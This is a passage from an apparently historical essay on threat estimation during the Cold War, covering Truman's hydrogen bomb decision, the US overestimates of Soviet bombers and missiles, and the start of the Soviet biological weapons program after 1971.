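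Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Conant had supported the AEC's work on the Super, with some doubts, until September 1949, before changing their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who had opposed the work on moral grounds in late 1945, now campaigned for it. These men reacted to the Soviet test in opposite ways, though they had all learned the same thing from it about what Soviet physicists could do.

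### The case for going ahead

Strauss (1949) gave the advocates' reasoning in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November. He argued that recent Soviet achievements showed a hydrogen bomb was within Soviet technical competence, that the Soviets had probably known the principle for years, and that "a government of atheists" would not give the weapon up on moral grounds. He thought the work might take about two years, so a Soviet project begun some years earlier "may be well along to completion".

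Strauss cited no report of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project. He took an American estimate of how long building the bomb would take, assumed the Soviets had started early, and concluded that theirs might be nearly finished. Harold Urey had reasoned in much the same way about German uranium plants in June 1942. Strauss's main argument, which did not depend on the dates, was that the United States should never be less well armed than a possible enemy, and that if it alone gave up the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily become the only country with one.

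The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote two days earlier that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a thermonuclear weapon while the United States had none. They wanted to find out whether the weapon was feasible but did not yet ask for a crash program. According to *Making the H-Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), Teller told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that nobody could assess the military importance of thermonuclear weapons without knowing more about them. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief and hinted that Congress might react badly if McMahon did not get the crash program he wanted.

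The AEC split three to two. In November 1949 its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, later printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean proposed first approaching Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then developing the Super if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

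All five AEC commissioners accepted that the Russians knew the ideas and "probably can develop a bomb" in about the time the Americans would need. They also accepted that by 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy. Their split therefore had little to do with Soviet physics. Dean feared that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and weaken Western Europe's confidence. Smyth doubted that Supers would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviets developed them, and added that the government could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. His point about reversibility seems a good argument for a government with so little information, as long as it would notice a mistake in time.

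### "Can the Russians do it?"

Truman appointed a special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. It met only twice, because Acheson found after a stormy first session that Johnson and Lilienthal could not work productively in the same room. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' views straight to the president. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, but he seems to have had little doubt. By 19 January he had told Acheson that the chiefs' position "made good sense". He also wanted to decide before the newspapers started a public debate.

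On 31 January 1950, the committee brought Truman its recommendation to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

These words come from R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy. Bundy thinks Arneson probably heard them from Acheson shortly afterwards. In Coffey's account, Truman said "What the hell are we waiting for?" instead. The exact words are uncertain, but in both versions Truman had already made up his mind.

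If Arneson's version is right, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, but not whether they were building it or what they could do with it that the United States could not counter with fission bombs. The answer he got was correct, but "we have no choice" follows from it only if a country must build whatever its rival can build, a premise the General Advisory Committee had rejected.

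The evidence of a Soviet program was thin. Neither the AEC's memorandum nor Strauss's letter cites any report of Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb. Acheson's advisers agreed that they had to assume the Russians were going ahead, as Leslie Groves had assumed about Germany. On the day of the decision, Truman also ordered the review of American strategy that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. His directive, quoted in that report, refers to the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability" but does not mention a hydrogen bomb being under way.

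In the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Arneson and Johnson, 1990), Arneson said that none of the four State Department officials most involved had needed to persuade the others, because they all thought there "really wasn't any choice". If the United States had not built the bomb, he said, the Russians certainly would have, and so would the British and the French, "maybe even Pakistan". He was speaking in 1989, and Pakistan can hardly have been on anyone's mind in 1949, so some of this is probably hindsight.

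#### Klaus Fuchs

Four days before the meeting, Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He had surveyed German physics journals with Rudolf Peierls in 1942, then worked at Los Alamos and attended the 1946 conference on the Super. Coffey counts the confession among the bad news that weighed on Truman, but Bundy thinks it came too late to affect the decision. The dates support Bundy's view, since Truman had sided with the Joint Chiefs more than a week before Fuchs confessed.

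The Fuchs case may have mattered more in the following weeks. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) had said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Within days the public learned about Fuchs. On 24 February the Joint Chiefs asked for all-out development, and Truman approved it on 10 March, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). Officials who had assumed that the Soviets knew the basic ideas now knew who had probably passed them on.

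Fuchs could not have given away a working design for the Super, because none existed. In early 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that made it possible.

### The two programs, 1949–1955

The Soviet Union did have a hydrogen bomb program, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a group working on it in 1948. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that the American and Soviet governments had both studied the bomb seriously for some years before giving it high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. The main events are below. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, a megaton is 1,000 kilotons, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons.

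| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | | First fission bomb |
| Late 1949 to March 1950 | Truman announces work on the hydrogen bomb, then approves an all-out effort | High-priority hydrogen bomb program begins |
| May 1951 | "George": a large fission explosion ignites a little fusion fuel | |
| 1 November 1952 | "Mike": 10 megatons, from a device too bulky to use as a weapon | |
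| 16 November 1952 | "King": about 500 kilotons, from fission alone | |
| August 1953 | | "Joe 4": a few hundred kilotons, partly from fusion |
| March 1954 | "Bravo": 15 megatons, in a form suitable for aircraft | |
| November 1955 | | First Soviet superbomb: a few megatons |

Judgments of how close the race was depend on how one interprets Joe 4, the American nickname for a Soviet test. Strauss treated it as a hydrogen bomb, only nine months behind Mike, and concluded that Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". York argues that it was not a superbomb. It used a fairly large amount of fission material to ignite a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and its yield was probably lower than that of King, which used no fusion. In York's view, the Soviets did not match Mike until November 1955, three years after the American test.

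American officials guessed correctly in 1950 that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb, so this case differs from the fear of Germany after 1942. But the officials' evidence was hardly better than Compton's had been.

### Whether the United States could have waited

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs. The Soviets would then have tested Joe 4 in August 1953, as they did. By then the Americans would have had the 500-kiloton King bomb, so the Soviets would have matched them in the size of a single explosion but not surpassed them.

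Joe 4 would have set off an American crash program with wider support than the one of 1950. The actual program took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. At the same pace, a program begun in August 1953 would have produced a comparable test in the spring of 1956. York thought it would probably have gone somewhat faster, because computers had improved and the booster tests would have supplied data on fusion. He estimated that the American superbomb would have arrived between September 1955 and April 1956.

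In his "worst plausible" case the Soviets still tested theirs in November 1955, in the middle of that range. A lead of a few months would have meant little, because it takes years to go from a prototype to a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. In his "most probable" case the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without Mike they would not have learned that a much better design existed, or had the clues to it that Mike's fallout may have given them.

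York also thought a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the odds of a successful agreement at much less than even but thought the large possible gain was worth a small risk.

Sakharov's memoirs are often quoted to argue that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet program. He wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. In his view, they would have taken an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's deliberations, but his account fits the other Soviet accounts, in which Bundy found no evidence of hesitation.

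This seriously weakens Conant and Oppenheimer's hope that the United States could lead by example. It weakens York's argument much less, because he had assumed from the start that the Soviets would go ahead. Coffey describes nearly the same sequence as York, in which a Soviet success sets off an American crash program that also succeeds, and concludes that the arguments against the Super could not have made any real difference. But if both countries would have ended up with the bomb anyway, it is hard to see why the United States had to hurry.

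York's reconstruction is weakest on the invention of the hydrogen bomb design. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for the George test, which the Americans had added to their plans because of the Soviet atomic bomb. If the United States had followed the committee's advice, there might have been no George test. York assumed that someone would have found the idea anyway in about the same time, or a little less. That is plausible, given how many able people would have been looking, but the timing of an invention is hard to predict. A delay of two or three years would have made the worst case much worse, though the United States would still have had its fission bombs.

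Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks it fails politically. He thinks no president could have renounced the hydrogen bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough without the heaviest political damage. He concludes that Truman chose rightly between the options in front of him, but that they were too crude.

### The test ban nobody proposed

Bundy had in mind a ban on thermonuclear tests, which the Fermi–Rabi annex came close to proposing. Each government could have continued theoretical work while promising not to test a thermonuclear device. The methods that had detected the Soviet test of August 1949 would also have detected a violation, so neither government would have had to admit inspectors, which Stalin would never have allowed.

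Bundy slightly overstates the case when he writes that nobody presented such a choice to Truman. The AEC told Truman in one sentence of its memorandum that two advisers would give up the Super only if the Soviets pledged to do the same, and elsewhere listed the belief that the United States could detect a first Soviet test. Nobody connected these two points for him, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain further.

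Stalin might well have refused, as Bundy admits, or agreed and prepared a test in secret. York's rough calculation suggests that this would probably have done the United States little harm. The two arguments are not fully consistent, because a strict ban might also have stopped the booster tests that York counted on to help the Americans catch up.

A ban of this kind had to come before the first test. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had asked Roosevelt's government for a crash program ten years earlier, tried to get the Mike test postponed to allow time for one. He followed the secrecy rules and argued his case in private, taking it as far as Acheson, who would not try to change a plan that by then had a promising design and strong political support.

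In a 1952 memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, William Foster, the acting secretary of defense, asked Acheson and Dean to consider expanding the work. He wrote that, based on the information he had seen, the United States had to assume that the Russians "may be as far along as we are". According to York's chronology, the Russians were about three years behind.

Someone suggested that Truman delay the Mike test until after the presidential election, and he took this as a proposal to let politics affect national security. Nobody asked him to delay it for the sake of a ban. The United States exploded Mike on 1 November 1952, three days before the vote.

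## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954–1961

A Soviet hydrogen bomb could threaten the United States only if the Soviet Union could deliver it, so from the mid-1950s American intelligence tried to forecast how many long-range bombers, and later missiles, the Soviet Union would have. It greatly overestimated both. Analysts based their forecasts on rough knowledge of what Soviet factories could make and on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted.

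### The bomber gap

The first alarm concerned the Bison, a new Soviet jet bomber that might have the range to reach American cities. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the episode in a 1983 chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. At an air show in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted a formation of ten Bisons, then two more formations of nine. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States.

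The attachés may have counted some aircraft twice. The historian Timothy Naftali said in a 2011 panel discussion, the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that the Soviets flew the same bombers around in a long loop. Kaplan treats this as an unconfirmed theory.

Analysts based most of the forecast on one Moscow factory, the Fili plant. They took its floor space from wartime German reconnaissance photographs and calculated how many bombers an efficient plant of that size could build. They assumed that the plant would run two shifts a day, that its output would rise with practice as it did in American aircraft plants, and that the Soviets would later open a second plant. The result was about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had separately found that the Soviets would need about 500 to hit all their presumed targets, which made the forecast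 easier to believe.

The Air Force assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten, but Edward Proctor's economists at the CIA noticed that the serial numbers on the bombers' tails didn't fit that assumption. In photographs, the numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant seemed to be building batches of five, and so about half as many bombers as the Air Force had estimated. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

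By February 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 135 heavy bombers in the middle of that year, about a quarter of the 500 once forecast. The United States kept building its own intercontinental bomber, the B-52, until 1962, producing 744 in all.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour and could not be shot down. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. U.S. intelligence agencies dropped their forecasts of a large Soviet bomber force, reasoning that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead. In December the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

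Kaplan, who gives slightly different dates, argues that Air Force Intelligence reused the number from its bomber forecast for ICBMs. A more charitable explanation is that both forecasts may have depended on the same list of American targets, but that would not make the ICBM forecast any better supported than the bomber forecast.

The table compares the main forecasts with what the Soviets deployed. Most of the figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter that used later intelligence to establish the true numbers. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies forecast the number of missiles. From February 1960 they mainly forecast the number on launchers, because a missile in storage is little use in a surprise attack.

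| Date of estimate | Whose figure | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agreed estimate | 500, possibly by mid-1960 | |
| 1958 | Agreed estimate | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | |
| February 1960 | Agreed estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
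| June 1961 | Agreed estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Agreed estimate | 10–25 at that date | |
| **Actual launchers** | | **4** | **91** |

Parkinson and Potter count four Soviet missile launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. People often say that the Soviet Union had four missiles in 1961, but it may also have had spares. On either count, the agreed forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for a date less than eighteen months away.

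In February 1960 the Air Force's forecast of 185 Soviet missiles for 1961 fell inside the agreed range, and even the Army and Navy expected about 140. The Air Force's view differed for later years, because it thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it.

### How the agencies made their numbers

#### Requirements and factories

The February 1960 forecast appears in the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. According to its foreword, the critical judgment was how many ICBMs the Soviets were aiming for, which the Board based partly on calculations of how many they would need. With 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviets could be very confident of severely damaging the air bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. The Board saw no sign of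 the crash program needed to build that many. It settled on 140 to 200, which it thought would be a substantial deterrent and allow a pre-emptive attack.

This was careful work, but it was still mirror-imaging. American planners had worked out what they would want in Moscow's position, checked that Soviet industry could supply it, and assumed that Soviet leaders had ordered it.

The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and burned a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that some time in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and to press on with better missiles. At the time, however, American analysts took the continuing SS-6 tests as a sign that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely.

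#### The missing tests

By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, which should have cast doubt on predictions that the Soviets would soon deploy 100 of the missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. He reasoned that if the Soviets were about to deploy 100 ICBMs, they must have run far more than six tests.

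Lanphier correctly saw that the forecast and the test count did not fit together. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, though the forecast could have been wrong instead. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who was preparing to run for president. A government committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It suggested that Lanphier's Air Force sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count. Lanphier had a reason to prefer his conclusion, because his company stood to sell more missiles if the Soviet program was large.

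The CIA was slow to reach the other conclusion. In August 1959 its panel of outside missile experts found that the Soviets had made 25 tests in all, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. That date was at least a year later than the one forecast before, but the number of missiles was nearly the same.

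#### Khrushchev's bluff

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June two of the CIA's main missile analysts accepted this as fact in a paper.

Naftali, who has worked with records of the Soviet leadership's discussions, argues that Khrushchev boasted because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and spend the money on missiles that would take years to arrive, so he needed the bluff in the meantime. But Americans who believed him built more missiles, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

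Khrushchev may have known how well his bluff about Soviet missiles was working. The historian John Prados pointed out that the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American army colonel with access to the National Intelligence Estimates.

#### What the U-2 could and could not see

The best American source was the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union at about 80,000 feet since 1956. It photographed the missile test ranges well but missed most of the possible deployment sites. Its flights were also a diplomatic risk, and President Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

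In April 1960 a government working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. The Air Force said the missiles were in places nobody had photographed. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at SAC, gave briefings claiming that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

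Incomplete photographs are better evidence than the Air Force allowed. Suppose the Soviets had placed 20 launch sites at random across the suitable territory, and the photographs covered a fifth of it. The chance of photographing none of the sites would be about 1 percent. With only one site, it would be 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and real sites are not placed at random. But they show that finding no sites, even with patchy coverage, can make a large force unlikely while providing almost no evidence against a small one.

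Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, judged from what American contractors told him that a Soviet program on the forecast scale would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. He found it hard to believe that the Soviets could hide all of that.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His targets included Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviets were installing the SS-6. According to Parkinson and Potter, the mission would have identified the launch facilities there. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

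#### Budgets

The three armed services competed for money, and their estimates of Soviet strength closely matched their budget interests. The Air Force wanted a large force of bombers and ICBMs, and its estimates of the Soviet force were high. The Army and Navy would have lost funding to an Air Force buildup, and by August 1960 their estimates were much lower. Everyone knew about these interests, so few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the low estimates seriously, although they were the closest to the truth. Naval intelligence had also damaged its reputation by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

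The CIA's own interest is less clear, since it had no weapons program to promote. Prados notes, however, that it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the services regarded as their own territory, so it had something to gain from proving the Air Force wrong. Its analysts did so on bombers but held back on missiles, partly because they too believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike, and a Soviet force of only a dozen missiles would have contradicted that belief.

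### Why British analysts came closer

British intelligence worked from much the same raw information but forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, mainly because its analysts made different assumptions.

*Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a thesis on British intelligence, quotes reports by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drew up Britain's agreed estimates. In late 1957 the committee told the prime minister that the Soviets could probably manufacture as many missiles as they needed, but that it had no evidence of production rates, locations or missile units, or of how the Soviets meant to use the weapons. The following year it reported considerable manufacturing but "as yet no proof that any weapon is in service". American estimators had similar gaps in their evidence and filled them by forecasting what the Soviets would want.

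In Britain, air force interests may have encouraged the opposite bias, toward playing down Soviet missiles. In a 1960 review, Field Marshal Gerald Templer wrote that no air force could "dispassionately" assess rockets that threatened its reason for existing. The Royal Air Force, which relied on bombers, took this as an accusation that it would understate the Soviet missile threat, and angrily rejected it. The American Air Force, by contrast, was going to own the American ICBMs, so Soviet missiles helped its case for them.

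British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, were relatively poor for most of the period. British analysts found it easier to be cautious about ICBMs because those missiles were aimed at another country.

### The Gaither report and RAND

In November 1957 the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed and which was named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, warned of a coming year of maximum danger, which Kaplan recalls as 1961. The committee warned that the Soviets might then be able to destroy so much of the American bomber force in a surprise attack that the United States could not retaliate in strength, or might use the threat of such an attack to blackmail it.

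Much of this argument came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, one of its strategists, presented it to the public in January 1959 in an article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He argued that deterring an attack depended on how many weapons would survive it, rather than on having as many as the enemy, and SAC's bombers sat on a few exposed bases.

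Wohlstetter had found a real weakness that was worth correcting no matter what the Soviets were building, but it seemed urgent because of the estimates of Soviet strength. RAND's analysts tried to allow for error by testing their conclusions against a smaller Soviet force. They had read forecasts of 500 ICBMs, so they thought an attack with 150 or 250 was a low assumption, but even those numbers were far above the true one. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its estimates to contractors, and RAND received only the Air Force's figures. Its analysts did not know that other agencies had begun to forecast far fewer missiles.

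Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at RAND in these years. He recalled in his memoirs that he did not join its pension plan, because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

The Air Force accepted the parts of this argument that suited it. It dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air, which wore them out sooner and strengthened the case for new ones. It resisted hardened shelters, which might have cost $10 billion and reduced the need for the other measures.

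### Eisenhower's silence and Kennedy's campaign

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from the start. When the charge began to spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and found that they depended on assumptions about production, including the second Bison plant, that had proved false. Eisenhower concluded that the new gap was probably no better founded.

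Eisenhower could not easily explain this in public. On 29 August 1958 Symington gave him a letter claiming that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and a radar station in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, but he mentioned neither. According to Kaplan, nobody in Congress knew that the U-2 existed.

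It is uncertain how much good telling them would have done. The U-2 had found no deployed missiles, but it had not photographed enough of the Soviet Union to show that there were none. Eisenhower was right to doubt the missile gap, though he was relying on his experience with the bomber gap as much as on the photographs.

In January 1960 Eisenhower's new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. His predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority". Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to ask why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told him that the new forecast also reflected better evidence, but the senators did not seem convinced. The change was sensible, since the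 ability to build missiles does not prove an intention to build them, but it looked like a trick because it came in an election year and helped the administration's side.

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for president. He said that the country was "losing the satellite missile race" through complacency and penny-pinching. He admitted that the figures were in dispute but favored assuming the worst. In an age of uncertainty, he said, "I want us to err on the side of security."

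Most Democrats got their numbers from Symington, who got his from the Air Force, which also leaked its figures to the press. Kennedy therefore heard the highest forecasts, along with official denials without evidence. He could reasonably have asked why officials were so firm in their denials, but seeing the secret estimates might not have changed his mind. In August 1960 Dulles still preferred a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, and by election day the agencies had not substantially lowered their figure for 1961.

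### How the satellites settled it

The United States began to correct its overestimate of Soviet missiles in August 1960, when Corona, a secret American satellite program, returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union after more than a dozen failed attempts. That one mission produced more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered enough ground that finding no missiles in them was informative.

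The Americans got more evidence over the next year. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The Americans slowly worked out what had happened and realised that the Soviets were already testing a replacement for the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM program was practically nonexistent.

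The June 1961 estimate reduced the forecast to between 50 and 100 launchers. US intelligence agencies still could not tell whether they had found so few because of poor coverage and Soviet secrecy or because few existed. Satellite photographs taken in June and July resolved the question by showing that some suspected sites were not missile sites and that others were barely under construction. On 21 September the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little increase in the following months.

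By then the true gap ran the other way. Bird and Bird judge that the United States was ahead in deployed ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. (In the 1970s a different group of critics would accuse the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces.)

### What changed, and what did not

American missile plans remained larger than the Soviet force even after the new estimate. The Minuteman was a new solid-fuel ICBM kept in underground silos, and the Kennedy administration was deciding how many to buy. Kaplan told the Kennedy Library audience that SAC wanted 10,000, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and the White House staff 600. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, chose 1,000. When Kennedy asked why, McNamara answered, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to."

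McNamara was cancelling other weapons at the time, including bombers and a missile defence system, and he thought he could not push the military any further. Naftali adds that officials also made the strategic argument that the Soviets might begin a major program tomorrow and be ahead in four years. Fear of a missile gap had helped to start the build-up, and officials now used the possibility of a future gap to help justify it. Whether the 1,000 Minutemen provoked the large Soviet build-up that followed is disputed, since the Soviets might have built as many anyway.

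The administration also had to decide what to do about Khrushchev, who was threatening the Western position in Berlin and did not know that the Americans had learned he was exaggerating Soviet missile strength. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, made clear in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Kennedy and his brother Robert had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone suggested using it to tell him beforehand.

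Naftali believes the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev's security policy had depended on the Americans not knowing how weak he was. Once they said publicly that they knew, he told his colleagues that war was now possible, and he put pressure on the United States around the world to keep it afraid of him. On this account, the missiles he sent to Cuba substituted for the ICBMs he did not have.

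The timing fits, and Naftali bases his account on Soviet records released in the early 2000s. But he grants that Khrushchev had many reasons for what he did in 1962, and nobody can know whether a private message would have produced a calmer response. Khrushchev had also been making threats over Berlin before the speech, so he was willing to take risks even without being embarrassed.

### Whether the estimates caused the scare

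In 1963 Kennedy asked several times for a study of how the mistaken belief in a missile gap had arisen. Naftali suspects that he wanted arguments for buying fewer Minuteman missiles.

The CIA wrote its own account of the missile gap in November 1968, as a talking paper for its director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. The paper is included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In it, the CIA admitted that the estimates "grossly overestimated" the Soviet program. It argued that they contributed to the crisis but "did not cause it", and blamed the shock of Soviet progress in 1957 and the public habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. It added that the intelligence agencies had neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates.

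Howard Stoertz, who wrote the paper, had worked on the estimates, so he was hardly a neutral judge. He was right that Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever the CIA wrote. But within about ten weeks of Sputnik, the December 1957 estimate had put a number and a date on the threat they feared, and politicians and journalists learned the number whether or not the agencies published it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that people who wanted a larger figure could also quote the top of an estimate's range and ignore the rest.

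The estimators had little choice about giving numbers, which is the paper's best defence. In a briefing note for Congress drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who supervised the estimates, wrote that the evidence on how many ICBMs the Soviets were producing and deploying was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". But the missile was the one threat for which the United States had no answer, and Kent did not think his analysts could refuse to guess.

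## The Soviet biological weapons program after 1971

Fear of Germany also helped start the British and American biological weapons programs. Britain began research at Porton Down in 1940 and the United States followed in 1942, partly because both thought the Germans were ahead. Germany was doing very little, and Hitler had forbidden work on offensive weapons. The Soviet Union, an ally of Britain and the United States, had been running a biological weapons program since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that German intelligence officers learned about it by questioning Soviet prisoners of war.

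The American program continued for more than two decades after Germany's defeat. President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969, just when it had "finally reached fruition", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, though it continued research on defences.

At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to a committee of Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Zilinskas dates the decision only to some time between 1969 and 1971. Also in 1971, the Soviet government dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet and American negotiators then removed two of the British provisions,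 a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet program violated it from then on.

Many Soviet officials and scientists wrongly believed that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons program. It is much less clear whether this belief influenced the decision of 1971.

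### Scale and secrecy

The Soviet biological weapons program was the largest any country has had. Leitenberg counts between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, and a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of them, and the rest belonged to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if the government expected a major war with the United States. A small group in the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, managed the military side, and the Military Industrial Commission oversaw the whole program.

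The new program was also meant to use genetic engineering, the technique of moving genes between organisms, which Western scientists were then inventing. The older Soviet program had worked with germs found in nature.

The Soviet government classified the program more strictly than its nuclear weapons because the program was about to become illegal. Russia has never released the papers on the 1971 decision. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who worked for Biopreparat, some of whom defected. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions. The scientists can describe what their superiors told them about the Americans but can only guess what Brezhnev's advisers believed.

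### What the staff heard about the Americans

Ken Alibek, a Soviet army doctor who became deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. He has said that he believed the Americans were cheating while he worked on the program. A Los Angeles Times article on his career (2007) reports that the Soviets assumed the American program had continued despite the treaty.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent about a decade interviewing people from the program for a history published in 2012. Everyone they interviewed who had worked in its secret laboratories had been made to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, whose officers said that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. Others may well have believed it, since most of what they could learn about the subject came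 from the state press, government journals or the intelligence services.

Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories once, in August 1972, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a party of four. The US government was turning the laboratories over to cancer research, but the conversion had hardly begun, and the journalist Nicholas Wade wrote that the building looked much as the army had left it. Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. His complaint had some merit, because he could learn very little from a tour of one empty building about what Americans were doing elsewhere.

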